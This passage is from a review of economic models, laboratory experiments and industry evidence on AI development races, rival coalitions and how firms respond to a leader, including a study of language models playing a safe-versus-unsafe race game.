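A player prefers leading to following when L is greater than F. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever V is above

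V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if L is greater than zero, which requires V to be above

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the values between V_P and V_S the "suicide region." In this region, each player rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. Kapelko shows that the region exists whenever D is greater than IS / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)].

With π = 0.9, S = 0.2, I = 10, D = 500 and V = 50, the leader's share of the prize is worth 36 after allowing for the chance of failure. Subtracting 50 for the expected loss from disaster and 10 for the investment leaves −24. The follower gets 9 − 50 = −41. Each player therefore races to lead, although both would prefer no race, which would leave them at zero. The suicide region in this example covers values of V from about 18.5 to 83.3. If D were ten times as large, leading would yield −474 and following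 −491. Leading would still be better by 17, and the region would extend up to 708. In this model, a worse disaster therefore deters no one and widens the range of prizes for which both players race at a loss.

The cancellation assumes that the risk is the same whoever deploys, and that a player that waits will end up as the follower because its rival will deploy anyway. If both could count on each other to wait, each would compare −24 with zero, and the size of D would matter a great deal. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable when the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Players in that model decide whether to race, whereas Tan assumes they are already racing, so his conclusion is only as strong as the case that a rival's deployment is inevitable.

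Dropping the first assumption can make the race worse. Suppose the follower gets nothing, and a developer believes that its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 88 percent. With D = 500, leading is worth an extra 500 × 0.02 = 10, because it prevents the riskier deployment. This extra 10, which Tan calls the "saviour premium," covers the whole investment, so the developer would rather lead than follow even if the AI were worth almost nothing. The belief doesn't have to be true, and each rival can believe that its own AI is the safer one.

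Tan considers sharing the prize as one remedy. In the first example, the suicide region disappears if the follower is guaranteed about 45 percent of the value. Rivals might in principle agree to this themselves, but in the model the share is fixed from outside. Kapelko objects that such remedies need an authority that can enforce them, and none exists worldwide.

### Seeing a rival stop

Drew Fudenberg, who helped devise the "top dog" and "puppy dog" strategies, has since published two models of AI races with Andrew Koh. In *Racing to Ruin*, from July 2026, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development risks a disaster that would end all profits. This risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology and ends when both firms have stopped.

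A firm gains by continuing as long as further progress raises its profit at a faster rate than the disaster hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. When the firms are level, this rule sets a limit beyond which neither goes, provided that each can see at once when the other stops. In one version, the firms compete for shares of a prize and the limit is

t = (1/κ) ln[(β + γ/2) / λ₀]

where β is how fast the prize grows as a firm's own technology advances, γ is how strongly its share depends on being ahead, λ₀ is the hazard at the start and κ is how fast the hazard grows. With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in their charts, the more advanced firm stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 periods after the start. If being ahead didn't affect a firm's share, both firms would stop after 1.0. Competition makes the technology more dangerous than it would otherwise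 have been, but the race still ends.

The race ends because stopping first is safe. At the limit, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and then have no reason to continue.

If news that one firm has stopped reaches the other slowly, both may race forever because each expects the other to. In the paper's numerical example, where racing for a single period carries a 63 percent chance of disaster, this can happen only if the delay averages more than 15 periods. Even then, both firms may stop instead. Slow news alone therefore looks like a fairly weak threat to restraint, at least when the danger is so great and obvious.

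Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If news takes two periods on average, the same example gives three outcomes:

- If each firm thinks there is less than a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, both race until disaster strikes.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together or race forever.
- Above 17 percent, rational firms may still race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows.

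These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that even a small chance of ending the race is worth a lot.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can also keep firms from stopping. When each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, two rational firms can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, neither stops, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if news takes less than about 0.6 periods.

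The results change if existing systems stay dangerous after development stops. Greater danger then prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect. Tan reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason.

### Slowing down without an agreement

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. "Pacing" means staying level with the threshold.

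A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at rate β as its rival's does. If both firms pace, profits grow at rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the firms run a disaster hazard, λ. The simplest case to work out has a constant hazard. Both firms then do better by pacing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

This doesn't guarantee that they will pace. A firm whose rival races regardless suffers the harm from the rival's progress either way, so by slowing down it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Racing therefore remains the best reply to a racing rival until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the outcomes are:

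| Disaster hazard, λ | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not a race from every starting point |

The table covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. Even when the firms can sustain pacing, they may not start. If the leader is already far above the safety threshold, it keeps racing, because it would give up too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up and would be exposed to danger in the meantime.

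In the middle range, a firm can provoke its rival without any coalition. Both firms may pace because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will race from then on, leaving it worse off than if it had held back. Here, unlike in Tan's model, more danger makes restraint easier. In Tan's model, the leader ends the race by deploying, and the follower faces the same risk whatever it does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms change the danger by changing their own speed, and they can respond to each other.

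Hidden capabilities weaken this restraint. Suppose new models become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag, when the firm releases them. A firm can then race in secret and keep the lead it has built when its rival finds out. With the numbers above, a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate (how much less a later dollar is worth) of 3, the firms can sustain pacing if the lag is no more than about 0.61 periods. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09 periods. In both cases the firms would do better if both paced, but they can't sustain it if cheating stays hidden for longer than the limit. If the hazard is 1 or more, they can sustain pacing at any lag, and if it is below 0.5, they can't sustain it at all.

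Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators follow their research. Openness made the race more dangerous in the earlier example, where teams choose only once, because teams could use information about skill to work out how many corners they had to cut to win. By contrast, firms that can observe each other's behavior can show restraint when their rivals do.

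### Why three labs go faster than they would choose to together

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among any number of labs, so it can show what happens when a third developer joins, which two-firm models can't. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Finishing a month earlier brings a lab its money sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the total danger. When there are N equal labs, each considers only its own potential loss, which is 1/N of what all the labs stand to lose.

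A lab will therefore accept another month's delay only if the delay lowers the hazard by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle:

Labs choosing separately: Nr + κ(N − 1)w

Labs bound by one common rule: r

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and w is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and w = 0.5, the first hurdle is about 8.3 percent, 33 times the second. The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the first hurdle.

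Gan applies this to a "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't reward speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, which nearly guarantees that the prize looks important. The prize accounts for 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if he removes its reward for speed first, but only 39 percent if he first makes each lab count the whole danger it adds. The common rule is also extreme,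 since it cuts research to 0.06 percent of computing power.

The effect of adding labs doesn't depend on the catastrophe numbers. When the prize is worth three times what each lab would keep anyway, the hurdle is 5.0 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. This assumes that more labs don't increase the total danger at a given level of research. If each lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

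In Gan's model of N labs, rivals respond to one lab's small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. Otherwise, they speed up. The condition always holds with two labs, but the prize must be more than three times as large with three labs and more than eight times as large with four. A lab is therefore less likely to reassure its rivals by holding back when it has many of them. However, the labs choose one speed and keep it, so they can't punish a rival for breaking a pact. Gan's model gives restraint less of a chance than *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* does.

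Publishing research can slow a race more than one lab's restraint can. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Delaying publication restores a lab's head start, and keeping research secret gives it a reason to speed up. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

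### A supplier that competes with its customers

A developer can also gain ground by holding back customers that compete with it. Many companies build products on models they rent from a developer that sells a similar product. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for instance, competes with coding tools that other companies have built on Claude. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models when such a developer gains by giving rivals slower or less reliable service than it gives its own product. Besanson writes that he knew of no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic favored Claude Code.

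Worse service pushes some of the rivals' users toward the provider's own product. It also drives away some of the rivals, along with the fees they pay. The provider discriminates if the first effect is larger:

αm·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] > pρη / q

On the left, α is how much of a product's quality depends on the service, and m is the provider's profit on each of its own users. The market share of the provider's product is s_U, and each rival's share is s. On the right, p is the access fee, ρ is the probability that a rival uses the service, q is the quality of service the rival gets, and η is how strongly rivals respond to quality. An η of 2 means a 1 percent cut in quality drives away 2 percent of rivals.

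Suppose the provider's product has 40 percent of the market, each rival has 10 percent and α is 0.75. The model's demand curve then gives m = 1.67. With Besanson's baseline values for everything else, including an η of 0.5, the provider gives its own product a service quality of 0.30 and its rivals 0.17. If market shares stay the same, the gap closes once η reaches 1.4. It also closes if the access fee is 2.8 times as high, because the provider then loses more when a rival leaves.

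Easy switching between providers protects rivals by raising η, since Besanson counts moving to another provider as one way of leaving. He probably understates this protection, because a rival that moves to an equally good provider keeps its product's quality, so the first provider loses the fee without gaining any users.

Switching can be easy at first and become hard later. In an extended version of the model, a provider treats everyone equally until customers have built their products around its service, then degrades the service until they are just willing to stay. Suppose a customer earns 10 with good service and could earn 9 elsewhere, but moving would cost it 4. The provider can cut service until the customer earns only 5. If moving costs 0.5, the provider can only push earnings down to 8.5, and if moving is free and the alternative is just as good, the provider gains nothing by cutting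 service. Besanson notes that software for sending requests to several providers may lower switching costs. Switching also gives no protection when a developer keeps its best model for itself or a few partners and nobody else sells one as good.

Besanson's estimates for individual companies are weaker than his general argument. He gives Google the widest implied gap in service quality, about 0.27, but his formula gives less than 0.05 with the values he lists for Google, whatever its market share. The model also has only one provider, so it can't show whether competing providers would bid for a mistreated customer or all treat their customers equally badly.

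### Where coalitions are missing

Of these six recent models, only Kapelko's lets developers choose to join forces. Tan's model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's have only two players, so a coalition would have no third party to oppose. When Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace, each holds back because of what the other would do, and they pool nothing. Gan's model has three labs, but the common rule is imposed on them. In Besanson's model, each customer decides alone whether to leave.

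In Kapelko's model, any two labs can share computing power, data and research findings, which raises the value of both labs' AI. He assumes that labs rarely do this on their own because such deals cost too much to arrange and enforce. He proposes a matchmaker that would set up the deals, charge a fee for each deal equal to the harm it adds, and spend the fees on safety research.

A deal that raises the value of labs' AI can do harm by speeding up deployment. In the example of the suicide region, players race to deploy once the AI's value passes 18.5. Two labs whose AI is worth 16 each would hold off, but a deal that raises their combined value by 20 percent would bring each to 19.2, and they would race. The deal can also fail if the safety research it funds makes AI more capable.

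In Kapelko's model, labs cooperate because they benefit from it. A third lab's lead doesn't make their deal more attractive, so the model can't distinguish a coalition provoked by that lead from one that would have formed anyway. It also can't show whether a leader would hold back for fear of uniting its rivals.

The models also differ in how pooling affects the race. In Kapelko's model, deals speed it up. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lengthens the takeoff from 18 to about 28 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. But each of Gan's two labs is no larger than each of the three was, whereas a lab formed by merging two would have twice the computing power.

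Under Gan's formula for winning the prize, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning. If the rivals merge and stay a year behind, the leader's chance rises to 71 percent because it has only one opponent. The merged lab must cut the gap from 12 months to less than 2.8 to have a better chance than the two labs had combined when separate. If the rivals instead share chips or research but still compete separately, any time they make up helps them, and cutting the gap to six months lowers the leader's chance to 44 percent. As in the general theory of mergers, rivals that want to weaken a leader do better to cooperate without merging.

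None of the race models includes a limited supply of chips that one developer can buy up before the others. In Gan's model, each lab's computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever its rivals do. The models therefore can't show whether developers cut off from chips would build a joint supply, or how much of its lead the buyer would have gained by then.

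## Experiments and simulated AI races

Researchers can run a laboratory contest many times and change one rule at a time, which nobody can do with real companies. The players are usually students or online workers competing for a few dollars under rules they can't change. Experiments with three unequal players are most relevant to rival coalitions, but most experiments framed as AI races have two players, so they show how one rival responds to another.

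### When two weak players face a strong one

In 1956, the sociologist Theodore Caplow considered groups of three in which one member is stronger than either of the others but weaker than the two combined. He predicted that the weaker two would join forces so that the strongest couldn't dominate them.

The psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the idea in 1957 with a simplified version of the board game pachisi. In games of this type, each player has a weight, such as 3, 2 and 2. On each roll of the die, every pawn advances by the number rolled times its player's weight, so the heaviest player always wins if everyone plays alone. Two players can instead add their weights and agree on how to split the prize. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) cites early results in which the player with a weight of 3 joined 28.9 percent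 of the alliances, while each of the others joined more than 85 percent.

Harold Kelley and John Arrowood suspected that the players had misunderstood the game. The early experiments mixed games that any pair could win with games in which the strongest player could beat the other two together. A player who had just won alone might have seen no need for an ally in the next game. *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions* (Vinacke and Gullickson, 1963) still used both kinds. Results for games that any pair could win were also inconsistent. Kline found that the two weaker players united in some studies, while all three pairs formed equally often in others.

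Wissink and colleagues used a game in which this misunderstanding is less likely. Three landowners hold 4, 3 and 2 acres, and a developer will pay €100,000 for at least 5 acres. Nobody can sell alone, any two can sell together, and the price is the same whichever two do. Players kept a small part of what they won, at most €10 for students and $5 for online workers. Each group made one deal:

| Owners who made the deal | Students (52 groups) | Online workers (80 groups) |
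|---|---|---|
| 3 acres and 2 acres | 67% | 65% |
| 4 acres and 2 acres | 29% | 27.5% |
| 4 acres and 3 acres | 4% | 7.5% |

Caplow's prediction therefore holds up fairly well, at least for people new to the game. There is some evidence that the effect weakens as players gain experience, so it may be weaker among AI companies, which bargain with the same few partners year after year.

The most likely reason for the result is that people expect to share money in proportion to what each brings. Under that rule, the smallest owner, with 2 acres, would get €40,000 in a deal with the middle owner but only about €33,000 with the largest. The middle owner would get €60,000 with the smallest and about €43,000 with the largest. The two weaker owners would therefore do better with each other, and 89 percent of their first offers went to each other. The largest owner typically asked for about €60,000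 in its first offer.

This differs from the balancing that Walt described, in which states combine because they feel threatened. The weaker landowners had nothing to fear from the largest one, and left it out because it was an expensive partner. Other developers could therefore combine against a leading one even if it had made no aggressive move. The leader might be able to prevent this simply by offering better terms. Across the two experiments, the largest owner got into the deal in 20 of the 32 groups where its first offer was more generous than the middle owner's, but in only 17 of the 72 where it was less generous. The players chose their own offers, so generosity may not explain the whole difference.

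How a player became strong also matters. *Strength-is-Weakness* reports three experiments with a total of 915 groups of three. Players excluded the strongest player more often when it had received its resources by chance. People may let someone claim a larger share if that person seems to have earned it. *Too big to prevail* (2022) found that strength can be a handicap when partners settle the split only after forming a coalition, because a powerful partner might reopen the deal. A company choosing between a dominant supplier and a smaller one faces a similar risk if switching later would be expensive.

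Coalitions can also fall apart. Preston had 40 groups of three play 30 games each. Most coalitions held, but partners broke their agreements in many games.

Applied to AI developers, these experiments probably overstate how often weaker parties will unite. The largest landowner's extra acres added nothing to the sale price, so potential allies lost nothing by leaving that landowner out. A leading AI developer brings its partners orders, customers and cash that a weaker one can't match, so they would usually lose money by excluding it.

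### Spending too much to win

In the Tullock contest, two firms competing for a $100 prize each spend $25 in equilibrium. People who play such contests in the laboratory commonly spend more than the equilibrium amount, which lowers their profit. If both firms spent $40, each would still win half the time, but its expected gain would fall from $25 to $10. Some players may overspend because they want to win for its own sake, and others because they misjudge their chances.

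People also take bigger risks when they compete. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites experiments in which players took more risk when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took most of the prize, although the effect varied with the rules and the players.

Companies may overspend less than the students in these experiments, because they have finance departments and lenders, and their mistakes cost billions rather than small sums. But a founder may want to win at least as badly as a student does, and a company spends mostly other people's money. The experiments make overspending on campaigns or chips plausible but don't show how large it would be.

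### A race between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han designed a game in which two players act as rival companies choosing between speed and safety. In each round, both choose simultaneously between Safe development, which moves a company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it by 1.5. They then see each other's choice. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds.

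Each round pays between 0.6 and 2.4 points, and an Unsafe choice always pays more than a Safe one. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, or splits them if the two are level. But a winner, unlike a loser, may suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

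For a race of nine rounds, these rules give a player the following expected points:

| Choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe throughout | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player Unsafe once, rival Safe throughout | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player Unsafe throughout, rival Safe throughout | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both Unsafe throughout | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win, and the payoff is large even at the highest cap. The rules therefore create strong competitive pressure, because a lead of half a step can decide who gets the whole prize. In real AI markets, several developers earn large revenues at once, and a developer with a slightly better model rarely captures the whole market.

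### The evolutionary model behind the game

The game is based on a mathematical model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the model, virtual players representing developers tend to copy whoever is earning more, rather than work out the best strategy. Some always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and some start Safe and then repeat their rival's last choice.

Suppose that Unsafe developers work s times as fast, that each has a probability p of a ruinous setback, and that the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Two Safe developers split the prize. Two Unsafe developers also split it but finish s times sooner, so each earns s(1 − p) times as much per round. Both are better off Unsafe only if

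p < 1 − 1/s

An Unsafe developer that meets a Safe one takes the whole prize, so Unsafe play can spread even when it makes everyone poorer. It tends to take over if it does better on average against an even mix of Safe and Unsafe rivals. Counting half the prize as ½, the Safe developer averages (½ + 0)/2 and the Unsafe one (1 − p)(s + s/2)/2. Unsafe play therefore wins out if

p < 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the two limits are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would do better if all played Safe but Unsafe play spreads anyway. Adding developers widens this zone, because one Unsafe developer is enough to beat the rest.

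If the prize is so distant that regular income matters more, Safe strategies take over unless the risk of a setback is low. This suggests that a race might be calmer when developers already earn good money from their current products. But the simulated players can only copy a strategy or match a rival, so the model can't show whether Safe developers would form a coalition against an Unsafe one.

### What human players did

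Of the experiment's three caps, 10 percent is below both limits, 60 percent is between them and 90 percent is above both. The 340 people who finished the experiment chose Unsafe about 64 percent of the time under the 10 percent cap and about 56 percent under each of the others. The rules of the two games differ somewhat, but in both, one would expect a sharp drop at the highest cap, which did not occur. Players' risk-taking in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

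Fernández Domingos and Han then built a new version of the evolutionary model with a fourth strategy, which starts Unsafe and afterwards copies the rival. According to a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), the model's standard settings predict 99 percent Unsafe play at the lowest cap, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. The model came close to the human results only after Fernández Domingos and Han cut the strength of imitation from 2 to 0.01, which left the virtual players only mildly inclined to copy success. The fit is therefore weak evidence of why people played as they did.

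The rival's last move predicted behavior better. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, controlling for the player's own last choice and position in the race. This looks like retaliation or self-defense, but some pairs may have played more aggressively than others from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to use a type of analysis that accounts for such differences by giving each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the estimated effect was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.057).

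The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in rounds after both sides had played Safe, but this result was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. By contrast, the estimates suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

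If players really do respond to a rival's last move, this supports the modest claim that one company's haste can make another hurry. But the game leaves out talks, regulators and harm to bystanders, any of which might make a real developer more careful.

### What language models did

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself, and compared 60 records of play per model with the 340 from human players. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 56 percent. The three Gemini models chose Unsafe most often, from 73 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

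The models also reacted to risk in quite different ways. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices, which Pham and colleagues measured with 20 players per model at each cap. The human rates exclude the first round.

| Cap | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Humans | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3% | 57.7% | 64.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
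| 60% | 15.1% | 49.6% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 80.1% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 56.7% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 69.9% |

Claude Opus 5 followed the most clear-cut policy, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. This policy earns two identical players the most points in a nine-round race. Mutual Safe play earns each player 59 points, while mutual Unsafe play earns each 61 at the lowest cap and far less than 59 at the higher caps. A model playing its own copy can follow such a policy without being exploited, but a person playing a stranger can't count on that.

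People varied much more than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, which covered 87 percent of the human and model records combined. Humans showed all eleven, while three patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of the patterns. A model may therefore be a poor stand-in for a group of people even if its average is close to theirs.

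Instructions could affect how the models played more than the game itself did. Pham and colleagues told some models their company executive's appetite for risk, on a six-step scale. Going from the lowest step to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. A researcher who uses language models to simulate AI companies could therefore get almost any level of aggression by changing a sentence in the prompt.

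It also isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their detailed test of understanding on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the state of the race after a new move only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have understood the game better, though five of them are also small, cheap versions.

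In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano between 84 and 87 percent. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players, although the evolutionary model would suggest that it should. The payoffs and prompts also changed with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding rivals. None of these games let the players pool their progress or agree to stop a leader.

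### Intelligence Rising

Players can form alliances in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of AI powerful enough to transform society. They play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, with at least four parties in each game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents lessons that the game's three senior facilitators drew from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

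Companies usually allied with their own government, American companies with the United States and Chinese companies with China, even though companies within each country were racing one another. Lasting cooperation was hard to achieve and usually came about when a government nationalized its developers or formed a partnership with them. Even then, players often deceived each other about agreements to slow down.

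All the players tried to gather chips, researchers and data, and they commonly stole one another's models or research secrets. Several players often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one bloc looked set to win, the losing side often took military action to stop it from deploying its system. This is the clearest case in these experiments of parties joining to attack a leader, but they were responding to the prospect of losing for good. The facilitators' account doesn't separate that fear from anger at earlier moves, such as hoarding chips.

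An outside expert drew out these lessons by asking the facilitators a structured set of questions, but the evidence is still what three people noticed while running a game they had a stake in. The designers wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and they started every group in something close to a race. They also gave players national roles and the option of military force, which makes blocs along national lines and armed strikes more likely than in a game about companies alone.

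The finding about governments may still apply in a milder form, with a threatened company turning to its own government before it turns to rivals. It is unknown whether players would have done this less if the leader had held back, because the lessons don't come from comparing otherwise identical games with more and less aggressive leaders.

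## What other industries show

Airlines and chemical producers have far more at stake than players in laboratory games. Researchers study them by comparing many similar markets, some where a threat appeared and some where it didn't. This method works fairly well for showing how one firm responds to another. Coalitions are too rare to study this way, so most of the evidence on them comes from single cases.

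### Building too much to keep rivals out

Chemical plants are expensive and hard to use for anything else, so the industry is a natural place to look for firms that overbuild to deter newcomers. In *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, Lieberman (1987) estimated what led producers of 38 chemical products to invest, and also looked at particular cases. If established producers were building to deter entry, they should have expanded in conditions where a newcomer would have waited. In general, the two groups invested in much the same way, and established producers rarely built excess capacity to keep others out.

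This counts against Spence's idea that firms hold idle plants as a threat. It is weaker evidence against Dixit's version, in which a firm deters entry with capacity it intends to use, because a plant built for this purpose looks like any other.

Established producers did respond once a newcomer arrived. *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987), a companion study of 39 products, found that in industries with only a few large sellers, established firms invested faster after an entry. When another established firm expanded, however, they cut back to make room for it. Firms in industries with many sellers didn't treat newcomers and established rivals differently in this way. Growing demand could explain the faster investment after an entry, but not why the same firms made room for each other. Frontier AI also has few large sellers, so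 a new developer might meet a harsher response than an established one making the same move.

A head start gave chemical producers little protection. *The learning curve, technology barriers to entry, and competitive survival* (Lieberman, 1989) found no sign that established firms' lead in past production deterred newcomers. Newcomers could get the technology for most products from several sources. Early entrants were also no more likely to survive than late ones.

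### What managers say they do

In *Empirical Evidence on Strategic Entry Deterrence* (1988), Robert Smiley surveyed product managers at nearly 300 American firms about how often they used various tactics to discourage new competitors. Roughly a fifth reported using excess capacity, far fewer than reported using advertising or patents.

A later article, *Who Deters Entry?* (Bunch and Smiley, 1992), separates tactics for new products from tactics for existing ones. For new products, firms most often built customer loyalty through advertising and took out many broad patents. For existing products, the most common tactics were to fill every niche in the product range, hide the results of very profitable divisions, and advertise. Firms deterred entry more often in concentrated markets with heavy research spending, and frontier AI is such a market.

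Managers may leave out tactics that could get them sued, such as pricing a newcomer out of the market, while freely reporting advertising campaigns. So the survey is probably better evidence of which tactics managers consider respectable than of how often they use the others. Ticket prices avoid this problem because they don't depend on what managers are willing to admit.

### What airlines did when Southwest came near

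When Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, began flying from Washington Dulles in October 2006, it already flew from Cleveland to other cities. Airlines flying between Dulles and Cleveland could see that Southwest might soon join them on that route. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, used earlier episodes like this one to separate the effects of threatened competition from those of actual competition. Once Southwest served both ends of a route, its chance of starting flights on that route was about 18.5 percent per quarter, some 70 times as high as when it served only one end.

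Their data come from a 10 percent sample of US domestic tickets from 1993 to 2004. In that period Southwest threatened 704 routes on which at least one of seven major airlines was flying. The table compares the majors' fares with their level two to three years before Southwest reached the second airport:

| Stage | Fares below the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Southwest opens at the second airport but doesn't fly the route | 17% |
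| Three or more quarters later, still not flying the route | 24% |
| Southwest starts flying the route | 21% |
| Three or more quarters after it starts | 29% |

The airlines cut a $200 fare by $34 before Southwest began flying the route, and by $58 in total. More than half of the cut was therefore a response to the threat of Southwest's entry alone.

Southwest might have chosen airports where costs were falling anyway. To check this, Goolsbee and Syverson compared threatened routes with the same airlines' other routes from the same airports. The estimated fare cut shrank only from 17 to 15 percent. Fares did not fall at neighboring airports. When Southwest threatened a route from Chicago Midway, fares on the matching route from O'Hare barely changed, although different airlines dominated the two airports.

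The airlines didn't add a statistically significant number of seats or flights. Their planes flew fuller instead, as one would expect from cheaper tickets. That agrees with the chemical studies but doesn't hold for every period. Between 2003 and 2012, full-service airlines added capacity when Southwest threatened a route, while low-cost airlines hardly responded.

The airlines' motive is less clear. On 223 other routes, Southwest announced its service in advance and started flying as soon as it opened at the second airport, so the incumbents had almost no hope of keeping it out. They made no significant cuts on these routes before it arrived, which suggests that the early cuts elsewhere were meant to deter it. But the difference between the two groups of routes could be due to chance. Goolsbee and Syverson also consider it plausible that the airlines were trying to make business travelers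 more loyal before Southwest could reach them.

By the end of 2004, Southwest was flying 533 of the 704 threatened routes. It's unclear whether the fare cuts failed on those routes, because nobody knows how many Southwest would have entered, or how much sooner, if fares had stayed high.

The timing matters more for judging what provoked what. Fares started to fall about nine months before Southwest opened at the second airport. Southwest typically announced a new airport about six months ahead, but people in the industry often knew earlier because the airline had to negotiate for gates. An AI developer's rivals could learn of a large computing contract just as early, from suppliers that serve them both.

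### Which moves draw a response

Other researchers have studied which competitive moves airlines leave unanswered. Chen and MacMillan (1992), in *Nonresponse and Delayed-Response to Competitive Moves*, found that airlines were more likely to respond when they depended heavily on the market under attack, and less likely to respond when the move was hard to reverse. *Action Characteristics as Predictors of Competitive Responses* likewise reports that airlines responded more often when a move affected more competitors or hit markets that mattered more to them.

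The finding on irreversible moves may be weaker support than it seems for the theory that a commitment makes rivals give way, because rivals that didn't respond might only have been unable to afford it. A move that is hard to reverse is usually expensive to copy as well. An airline can match a price cut overnight, but matching a new hub takes years and a lot of money.

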